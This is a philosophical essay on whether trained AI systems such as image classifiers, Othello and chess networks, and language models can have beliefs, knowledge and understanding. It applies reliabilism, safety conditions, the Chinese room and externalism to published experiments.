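In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. A rat may learn to press a bar when it hears a tone, because pressing the bar while in the state that indicates the tone has led to food. Some systems that learn meet this condition, but a thermostat doesn't, because engineers who already know what its metal strip indicates wire the strip to the furnace.

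The cat network resembles the rat in that nobody assigned its hidden units their functions. Training strengthened the connections from units that helped to indicate cats. But the rat learned because it needed food, whereas the network needed nothing, and the people who labelled the photographs decided what counted as success. So the network has no beliefs if a believer must have needs of its own, though if learning is enough, there is more reason to attribute beliefs to it than to the thermostat.

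## Is being reliably right enough for knowledge?

Reliability is an attractive way to tell knowledge from a lucky guess, because a system can be reliable without being able to explain itself. In 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong compared a knower to a thermometer. A good thermometer reads 20°C when the room is at 20°C and 25°C when it is at 25°C, because laws of nature connect the reading with the temperature. *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* (Mattey 2002) explains that Armstrong thought the same sort of connection turns a perceptual belief into knowledge. Anna knows the cat is on the mat if laws of nature ensure that, given her belief, the cat is there. She doesn't need to know anything about those laws.

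That "must" is as strict as Dretske's demand for certainty, so a network that sometimes mistakes other things for cats fails Armstrong's test even when it identifies a cat correctly.

Alvin Goldman proposed a more lenient account of justification in 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out. Suppose Arthur has good reason to believe two things, and a third follows from them. But he believes the third only because he wants it to be true. His belief is not justified, even though he has the evidence for it, so what matters must be how he came to believe it. Goldman's theory is that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, where

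reliability = true beliefs the process produces / all beliefs it produces

Perception and memory score well on this measure, while wishful thinking and guesswork score badly. Goldman left the required ratio vague, but it has to be well above one half. If the cat network has beliefs and is right 97% of the time, its beliefs could be justified under this theory.

However, a high ratio of correct answers can be easy to get. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, considers a disease that 2% of patients have. A program that calls every patient healthy will be right 98% of the time without using any information about them.

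### Could it easily have been wrong?

Reliability also doesn't rule out every lucky success. If I look at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14, I form a true belief by a reliable method, reading a clock, but I don't know what time it is. Many philosophers therefore add a safety condition. I know something only if I could not easily have been wrong, meaning that my belief is true in all similar situations in which I would still hold it. If I had looked a minute later, I would still have believed it was 8:14 and been wrong, so my belief is not safe.

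Goldman's fake-barn example shows how much safety depends on the surroundings. Henry drives through an area full of convincing barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he could easily have looked at a façade. Now suppose a camera in a toy shop points at the one real cat among many perfect toy cats. The network correctly outputs "cat", but it could easily have been wrong. If the same cat sat in a house without toys, the network could do the same calculation and its answer would be safe.

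It is hard to say which situations are similar enough to count. Mattey discusses a man who sees his secretary at her desk but could not tell her from her identical twin. If the twin is in the same building, he could easily have been wrong. If the twin lives in Australia and has vowed never to return, her existence doesn't seem to matter. Similarly, pictures altered to fool a network may matter on a public website that attackers use, but not on a laptop that holds only family photographs.

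Robert Nozick proposed a different condition in 1981, that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. This excludes the program that calls everyone healthy, because it would call a sick patient healthy too. Saul Kripke found a strange consequence of this condition. Suppose the barn Henry sees is red, and nobody could build a red façade. If it had not been a red barn, he would not have thought it was one. But if it had not been a barn, he might have been looking at a white façade and still have believed it was a barn. By Nozick's condition, Henry could know that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn.

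### Reliable at what?

To measure reliability, we also have to decide which process to measure. Suppose a network correctly labels 97% of test photographs, 60% of sketches, and almost none of the images altered to fool it. We give it an unaltered photograph of a black cat in dim light, a kind of photograph it gets right 85% of the time, and it outputs "cat". Let's assume that this output expresses a belief and that knowledge requires at least 95% reliability.

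| Description of the process | Reliability | Does the network know? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | 97% | Yes |
| Labelling photographs and sketches, in equal numbers | 78.5% | No |
| Labelling photographs, sketches and altered images, in equal numbers | About 52% | No |
| Labelling dim photographs of black cats | 85% | No |
| Labelling this photograph at this moment | 100% | Yes |

Every row describes the same event, but the verdict differs between rows. The verdict also depends on the mixture of pictures. If 98 in every 100 were photographs, one a sketch and one an altered image, overall reliability across the three kinds would be about 96%, and the verdict would change to say that the network knows.

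How reliable an ability is depends on how broadly we describe it, which philosophers call the generality problem. It also arises for people, since someone who sees a maple tree on a sunny afternoon is using perception, vision, and vision in good light. Demin and Frolov think the problem is especially acute for neural networks, because they think reliability is the only one of their three conditions for knowledge that machines can meet. A network's ability to recognise objects in general isn't reliable enough. But if we describe the ability as recognising this cat in this picture now, it counts as reliable whenever the network is right, so every lucky guess becomes knowledge.

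One solution is to use psychology to choose the description. We can ignore the green socks someone was wearing when they saw the tree, because the socks had no effect on what they believed. James Beebe proposed starting with the algorithm that produced the belief and dividing its uses into groups until further division makes no difference to reliability. This looks promising for a network, since we know its algorithm exactly. We would separate photographs from sketches, then dim photographs from bright ones. But a network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same picture, so we could keep dividing until each group contained only successes or only failures. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson raised this sort of objection to Beebe, arguing that his method can count a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true.

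Olsson prefers to rely on how people ordinarily describe the process. When people name an object, they overwhelmingly choose a word of medium generality, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In experiments by Martin Jönsson, people tended to agree on how a character in a film clip had reached a belief. They might agree to describe the network's process as "recognising pictures". But this description works for people partly because anyone who recognises a cat in a photograph can usually recognise one in a sketch too, which the network often can't do.

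Another solution, from Juan Comesaña, is to describe the process as forming a certain belief based on certain evidence. If the network's evidence is the exact grid of numbers, the description again covers only a single case. If the evidence is the pointed ears, the description is more useful, but we first have to find out that the network relies on the ears, so an explanation of the network would help us decide whether it knows.

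Goldman later argued that we often don't need to solve the problem. If Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that she has a reliable technique without being able to describe it. An engineer can likewise publish the figures for photographs, sketches and altered images and let users decide which ones matter to them. Demin and Frolov consider another practical answer, that a machine should be right in situations similar enough for the job it was built to do. They note that this doesn't settle whether the machine knows anything.

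### The space above the shoulders

Vandenburgh, drawing on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, describes a network that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with and without Covid came from two different collections, which also differed in ways unrelated to the disease, such as how much space was visible above the patient's shoulders. The network used such differences, so it did very well on test X-rays from the same collections and less well on X-rays from elsewhere.

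Suppose the network correctly outputs "Covid" for a new patient partly because of the space above her shoulders. This resembles the stopped clock, since both answers are right for the wrong reason. But Vandenburgh points out that reading clocks is a good method that failed because this clock was broken, whereas the network's method is itself faulty.

Vandenburgh therefore compares the network to a court that has only statistical evidence. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, it probably owned the bus that caused an accident. But a court should not hold the company liable on this basis, because the figure is not evidence about that particular bus.

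The X-ray diagnosis may also fail the safety condition, because the patient could easily have had only a cold and stood in the same position, and the network might still have output "Covid". We can test for this by moving the edge of the picture and checking whether the output changes.

However, a cue can be irrelevant to a disease and still be a good sign of it. I can know that a man is seriously ill because he is in intensive care, although his bed didn't make him ill. If a hospital always positioned Covid patients differently, the space above their shoulders might be a reliable sign there too. But the network's cue depended on how researchers had put together two collections of pictures, so it could easily fail in a hospital.

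### Who knows in a screening clinic?

So far we have considered the network alone, but people often use AI as part of a larger procedure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those who worked without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

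Mammography screening is another case in which we learn little from a single truth ratio. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), 420 of the 53,043 women in the AI group had cancer, and screening found 338 of these cases. The procedure gave the right result for about 98.4% of the women. A program that cleared everyone would have been right about 99.2% of them and would have found no cancers.

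Who deserves the credit for the 80.5%? Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the work was divided:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists first read the pictures unaided and then saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
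4. The radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests. They had instructions to recall the women in the highest 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms.

The AI never made the final decision, and the trial had no group in which it worked alone, so we can't credit the AI with the 80.5%. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected about 98% as many cancers as the standard procedure in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD. So an AI may be about as good as radiologists at detecting cancers.

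We might instead say that the radiologist knows and the AI is her instrument. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a view of this kind, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. This fits well when the AI's mark draws the radiologist's attention to a lump that she then sees for herself, because the judgement is plainly hers. But if she sees nothing suspicious and recalls the woman only because of the AI's score, her judgement is only as good as that score.

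This still leaves out the sorting in step 2, which can help find a cancer by sending the picture to a second radiologist. The procedure as a whole achieved the 80.5%, so perhaps we should ascribe the knowledge to the clinic. Goldman proposed that a group's belief is justified if its members' beliefs are justified and the group has a reliable way of combining them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) similarly treats a language model together with its records, tools and human reviewers as one "arrangement". An arrangement includes only what can actually correct the output, because otherwise we could credit every chatbot with all of human science.

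Reynolds adds that an arrangement need not be a thinking subject, so we can call it reliable without having to say that it knows anything. Choosing which arrangement to assess also brings back the generality problem, because the same model will differ in reliability depending on whether it can look up records.

Even the whole clinic does not know whether a woman has cancer when it recalls her. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Lång and colleagues found that 244 of the 861 women recalled in the AI group (about 28%) had cancer. At this stage, the clinic can know only that she needs another test.

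### Mr Truetemp

Internalists object that reliability is not enough for knowledge, because a knower must also have some grasp of why the belief is likely to be true. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thinks this belief is not justified, because from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch.

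Keith Lehrer turns Armstrong's comparison into a story. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the result. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts these thoughts and never checks them. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Mr Truetemp does not know this.

Goldman agreed that Norman and Truetemp don't seem to know. He suggested this is because we judge a belief by comparing the way it was formed with familiar good and bad methods. Clairvoyance and implanted thermometers match none of the good ones, so we withhold approval even though they are reliable. If he is right, we should be wary of our reluctance to credit machines with knowledge, because it may only reflect how unfamiliar their methods are. But Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, objects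 that we might expect an unfamiliar method to leave us with no opinion rather than a negative one.

Nagel's own reply is that Truetemp is not reliable. The device produces accurate thoughts, but Truetemp then has to accept them, and accepting puzzling thoughts without checking them is a bad habit. It would have given him false beliefs if the surgeon had implanted a faulty device. We could instead imagine that he forms the beliefs without thinking about them, as we do when we see. But then, Nagel argues, it is hard to judge his case by intuition, because the story encourages us to imagine him reflecting on his thoughts.

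If Nagel is right, the objection has little force against the cat network, which has no second stage for questioning its labels. It may have more force against a user. A doctor who accepts diagnoses from an unmarked box without knowing how accurate it has been is in much the same position as Truetemp.

*Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that readers make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp because the story leaves out so much. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several reliabilist replies to the story unsuccessful and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, roughly the idea that a belief can lose its justification because of a problem with how one came to hold it.

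### Does a driverless car know the way home?

Ernest Sosa allows both sides to be partly right. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots with skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Sosa thinks knowledge is apt belief, which is true because of the believer's competence. He calls this animal knowledge. To have reflective knowledge, the believer must also competently judge that the belief is apt. Truetemp might have animal knowledge of the temperature, but he lacks reflective knowledge.

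*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses Sosa's distinction to argue that a system that acts correctly but explains its action wrongly succeeds by luck. But the wrong explanation alone doesn't show this, because an archer with a mistaken theory of archery can still hit the target through skill.

Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies Sosa's account to a driverless car. For Sosa, competence depends on skill, on being in good shape and on the situation. The car has learned to drive from large amounts of data, its sensors can detect a flat tyre, and its training covered many kinds of road and weather. If it gets its passenger home safely, it does so because of this competence, so Anneborg concludes that it has animal knowledge. But a person might decide that the roads are too dangerous and walk, whereas the car would try to drive. It therefore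 lacks reflective knowledge, which Anneborg suspects requires consciousness.

The car's success mainly shows that it knows how to drive, and a further argument is needed to show that it knows that something is so. The link with consciousness is also doubtful. Engineers could build a car that estimates its chance of a safe journey and won't start if the chance is too low. If its estimates were accurate, it would meet part of Sosa's requirement, whether or not it was conscious. Whether language models can estimate their own accuracy is an empirical question. Anneborg also suggests that reflective knowledge might really be wisdom, in which case the car would lack wisdom but not knowledge.

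Sosa's account also has trouble with the fake barns. Henry's belief that he sees a barn is correct because his eyesight is good, so it seems apt, but many philosophers deny that he knows. Duncan Pritchard therefore requires both competence and safety for knowledge.

### Five definitions for language models

Researchers who study language models often say that a model "knows" a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this practice with five philosophical definitions of knowledge, which they adapted to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

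| Definition | When a model knows p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and all its consequences, and nothing that conflicts with p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and we can find a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
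| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about p and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Fierro and colleagues found that most tests of models' knowledge are loosely based on definitions of knowledge as true belief or useful prediction. But these tests usually check only the fact itself, not its consequences. A model might give Berlin as the capital of Germany, then give Hamburg when someone rephrases the question.

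Intellectual virtue, the most popular definition, is also one of the hardest to test, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a model aims at the truth. The "knowledge bank" definition is based on Williamson's view that knowledge is basic, but we may learn little about that view from the definition's unpopularity, because Williamson holds that we can know only truths, while a model's knowledge bank could contain falsehoods.

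The respondents also disagreed about whether language models know anything at present. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, compared with 34% and 31% among computer scientists. Asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

To show how much the definition of knowledge matters, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers conflict, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under the true belief definition. It does know this under the useful prediction definition, because its beliefs about the consequences are mostly right. It also counts as having a justification, since it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked for one.

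The true belief definition seems too strict here. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, forgetting the exceptions, but we would still say they know that a platypus is a mammal.

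## Does knowledge require understanding?

People can know that a platypus is a mammal without understanding why biologists classify it as one. They can't know it without understanding what "mammal" means. We use the word "understanding" in both cases, which makes the following argument look stronger than it is:

1. Knowledge requires understanding.
2. Machines do not understand anything.
3. So machines know nothing.

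If "understanding" means understanding why something is so, the premise that knowledge requires understanding is false. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how it worked. The premise is more plausible if it means that Anna can know that the cat is on the mat only if she grasps what it means for a cat to be on a mat. To conclude that machines can't know anything, critics therefore have to show that machines grasp no meanings, not just that a network trained to recognize cats can't explain why cats have whiskers.

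According to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen thinks genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) instead think that understanding signs takes intuition as well as rules for processing them. They argue that machines can't understand if meaning can't be reduced to such rules, and that we can explain what machines do without supposing that they understand. But this second point doesn't show that machines lack understanding, because a neuroscientist might one day explain everything Anna says in terms of her neurons, and she would still understand it.

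### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that following rules is not enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. More symbols arrive, with rules for choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, though he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

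The argument applies to the cat network too. Suppose we gave Searle the numbers that make up a photograph and the network's millions of weights. After years of multiplication, he would write down the number of a label without knowing that the photograph showed a cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's wider target is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by the material that plays them. If he is right, a general-purpose model understands no more than the cat network does.

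A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only part of the system. No single neuron in his brain understands English, yet he does, so perhaps the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his head might then contain two systems. If we asked him in English what a Chinese story was about, he would say he had no idea, and if we asked in Chinese, he would tell us. The reply doesn't prove that the second system understands anything, but it does show that we can't settle the matter by asking the English-speaking one.

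Others suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle objects that the cameras would only send him more symbols. He adds that people who give this reply abandon the claim he was attacking, because they now say that understanding takes a program plus causal connections with the world. That seems right, but machines might still be able to understand, since engineers can build those connections.

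In a further reply, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle says the simulation would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. However, he doesn't say what gives the brain this power, so we can't check whether a computer lacks it.

### A parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom deny that responding reliably is enough for knowledge, whatever the responder is made of. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red might be as accurate as a person, but it would not know that the thing is red.

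Brandom says the parrot can't use "red" in reasoning. A person who calls a tomato red can conclude that it is coloured, that it isn't green and that it is probably ripe. The person may withdraw the claim if told that the lighting is red. For Brandom, grasping a concept means knowing how to use such connections, so nobody can grasp only one concept. Sellars wrote in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

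Sellars also required observers to know that their own reports are reliable. Brandom is more lenient. Some people can tell male chicks from female without knowing how they do it, and he allows that they can know a chick is male if other people can vouch for their reliability. But they must understand the claim, for example by knowing that a male chick won't grow up to lay eggs.

By this standard the cat network is like a parrot, since it can't infer that a cat is an animal. A general-purpose language model does much better because it can make such inferences and respond to objections. It is less clear whether the model commits itself to anything. Brandom thinks people who make a claim take on a responsibility to defend it, but a model may say the opposite in its next conversation.

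Many philosophers find the standard too high, because it seems to imply that a dog doesn't know where its bowl is. But a weaker version is hard to reject. If a system can do nothing with the information that a cat is present except output "cat", there is little reason to say it understands what a cat is.

### Lucie's credit score

Externalists hold that what a system's signs are about depends on their history and surroundings as well as their shape. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, recounted in the Harvard Gazette, an ant crawling on sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The line is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him.

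In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply this idea to neural networks. They imagine that a network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, which doesn't help. Then it explains that engineers trained the network on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

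Cappelen and Dever think this history gives the score its meaning. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, in which "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects our use of the name to him, even if most of what we believe about him is false. They think existing theories of this kind rely too much on features specific to people, so they look for more abstract versions that can also apply to machines.

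This account helps with the problem that the cat network's output might equally be about cats or a furry texture. The people who labelled its training pictures were labelling cats, so the output "cat" means cat, and the network makes a mistake if it gives that label to a fur coat. Similarly, the output of the network that relied on the space above patients' shoulders still meant "Covid", which is why we can call some of its diagnoses false.

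But a sign can have a meaning without understanding it. A thermometer reading of 20°C is about the temperature, though the thermometer understands nothing. Cappelen and Dever leave aside whether machines are conscious. Their account answers the complaint that a network's outputs are meaningless in themselves, but it doesn't by itself show that SmartCredit grasps what a credit risk is.

Externalism also suggests that people often need only a slight grasp of a word to refer to things and know facts about them. Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community with experts who could. If a gardener told him there was an elm in the park, he could know that there was. But Putnam did know that an elm is a tree, and the cat network has no comparable grasp of "cat".

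### Knowing how to play Go

Someone who doubts that narrow AI systems grasp any meanings can still say that the systems know how to do things. A Go program can play Go without understanding a sentence about the game. Ryle's account of skill seems to allow this. He argued that intelligent action can't always depend on first considering a fact about how to act. Considering a fact can also be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require first considering another fact, and so on without end. For Ryle, a boy who plays chess well knows how to play, even if he can't state the rules.

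But Ryle didn't think good performance was enough. A clock keeps time and a trained seal does its tricks perfectly, but we don't call them intelligent. Skilled people also notice their mistakes, correct them and adapt to new circumstances. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, meets part of this requirement. It played well in positions that had never come up before, and its search looked ahead and rejected moves that turned out badly. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators.

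Such skill can have strange gaps. In 2023 an amateur named Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. A strong human player would have seen the danger, if not at first, then after losing a few games that way. Ryle thinks of knowing how as a set of many related dispositions, so he could say that the program knows how to play Go but has only some of them.

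In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the intellectualist view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They pointed out that "Hannah knows where to find a café" means that she knows, of some place, that it is a place to find one, and they analysed "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" in the same way. They argued that this doesn't lead to Ryle's regress, because people can use a fact without considering it, as most of us do when we open a door without first thinking that turning the handle will open it.

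If Stanley and Williamson are right, anyone who denies that a Go program grasps any facts must say that it can play Go but doesn't know how to. Stanley and Williamson accept that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, since an expert pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play the piano. But it sounds odd to say that AlphaGo beat Lee without knowing how to play. We might take this as evidence for Ryle, or as a reason to say that AlphaGo knows some facts about Go.

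### An Othello board inside a network

These accounts are easier to apply if we know what a narrow system has learned. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the colour of every disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network saw only the sequence of squares played, with no rules and no indication that there was a board. In new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a network on data that excluded every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. In games with that opening, it made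 illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised games.

To look for a representation of the board inside the network, the researchers trained a small separate program for each square to work out from the network's internal values whether the square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, these programs were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. The researchers then changed the internal values so that, for example, a white disc appeared to be black. The network's predictions changed to fit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position in its list of legal moves, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game.

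Simple linear programs at first had error rates above 20% when reading the discs' colours. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the same black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models and found that the models had learned similar representations of the board. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

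In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn a new task. They assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board position and gave a network a few examples to learn from. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two games that had reached the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Othello training did help four other kinds of network. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that didn't affect which moves were legal.

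These results fit together if the network tracks the board mainly to find legal moves. Brandom could say that its record of a square works a little like a premise, because changing the record changes which moves the network treats as legal. This is more than the parrot can do with "red". But a player who understands that a square is black can also use that to work out who is winning.

Searle would object that he could update a grid of marks by following rules without knowing that the marks stood for discs. This objection is weaker here than in the case of Chinese, because a black disc, unlike a cat or rain, is little more than its role in the game. Someone who kept the grid correctly would therefore understand much of Othello without knowing its name.

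An externalist might even say that the symbols in two networks have different meanings although the networks do similar calculations. Li and colleagues trained one network on random games generated by a program, which involved no actual discs. They trained another on records of championship games, so its symbols can be traced back to real boards.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many human concepts in its network, such as whether a player is in check or could face checkmate on the next move. Many of these became easy to predict from the network's activations only after about 32,000 of its million training steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values it gave to the pieces were close to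 those in chess books. The researchers did not test whether the network used the concepts it appeared to represent.

Human concepts may also describe only part of what such networks do. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could detect human concepts in a different chess network with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

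Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. Then they searched for a list of numbers v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal values in the better and the worse line. The idea is that v picks out something the better line has more of. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could describe equally well using patterns from human games.

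Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen.

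Together, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move, which counted as the correct answer, on 25% of the puzzles at first and 47% later. They may have learned the concepts, or only learned to look for unnatural moves. The later puzzles could also have been easier, and the study had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

Even if the grandmasters gained knowledge from AlphaZero, it doesn't follow that AlphaZero had that knowledge. People can learn a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't know its age. Unlike the tree, AlphaZero used what it had learned to choose its moves, which is what Ryle would expect of a skilled player. Brandom would point out that one grandmaster could explain that a queen move stopped a knight and protected a pawn, while AlphaZero could only show what it would play next. The researchers had to turn its moves into lessons.

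### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer that predicted planetary orbits without yielding Newton's law of gravitation. It had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million sequences of positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

According to Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force. They supplied 1% of the correct values for the planets of our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19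 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The test was fair, since a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law.

This is good evidence that the network did not understand why planets move as they do, but it doesn't show that the network failed to know where a planet would be. Kepler lacked Newton's law too, and he wrongly thought something like magnetism drove the planets round the sun. If we say Kepler knew where Mars would appear, we can't deny the network similar knowledge merely because it lacks Newton's law.

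The failure also depended on how the researchers set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, and it never fully learned how they were arranged. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with random noise added during training. They varied how many past positions it could use and tested how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal values.

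| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing. For a short time step Δt,

x_next ≈ 2 × x_now − x_before + a × Δt²

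where a is the acceleration that the force causes. If a planet moves from 10.0 to 10.8, it would reach 11.6 without any force. If it reaches only 11.5, the missing 0.1 is due to the sun's pull, so a network that predicts 11.5 has to take that pull into account.

The task was easier than the one Vafa and colleagues had set. There was one planet, and the sun's pull followed the same formula in every example, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also did not change the network's internal values to test whether it used the force to make its predictions. Still, their results show that accurate prediction is poor evidence of understanding why a planet moves as it does, because the network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented the force.

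An externalist can say that both networks' outputs are about the positions of simulated planets, since both learned from the same kind of data. For Brandom, what a network can infer from a position also matters. A network that represents the force might draw conclusions that one with only an ellipse could not. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network that represents the force would also cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

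## Can a trained system report what it knows and why it decided?

A loan officer who has forgotten why she turned someone down might guess that the applicant had missed a payment. If the guess is correct, she may be right only by luck. She knows why she decided only if her report is true and depends on what actually led to the decision. We can apply the same test to a trained system's reports about itself. If training on examples could make such reports reliable, the system could explain its own decisions transparently.

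The cat network can only output labels, so it can't report anything about itself. Most of the relevant experiments use language models, which are not narrow systems.

### An honest weather reporter

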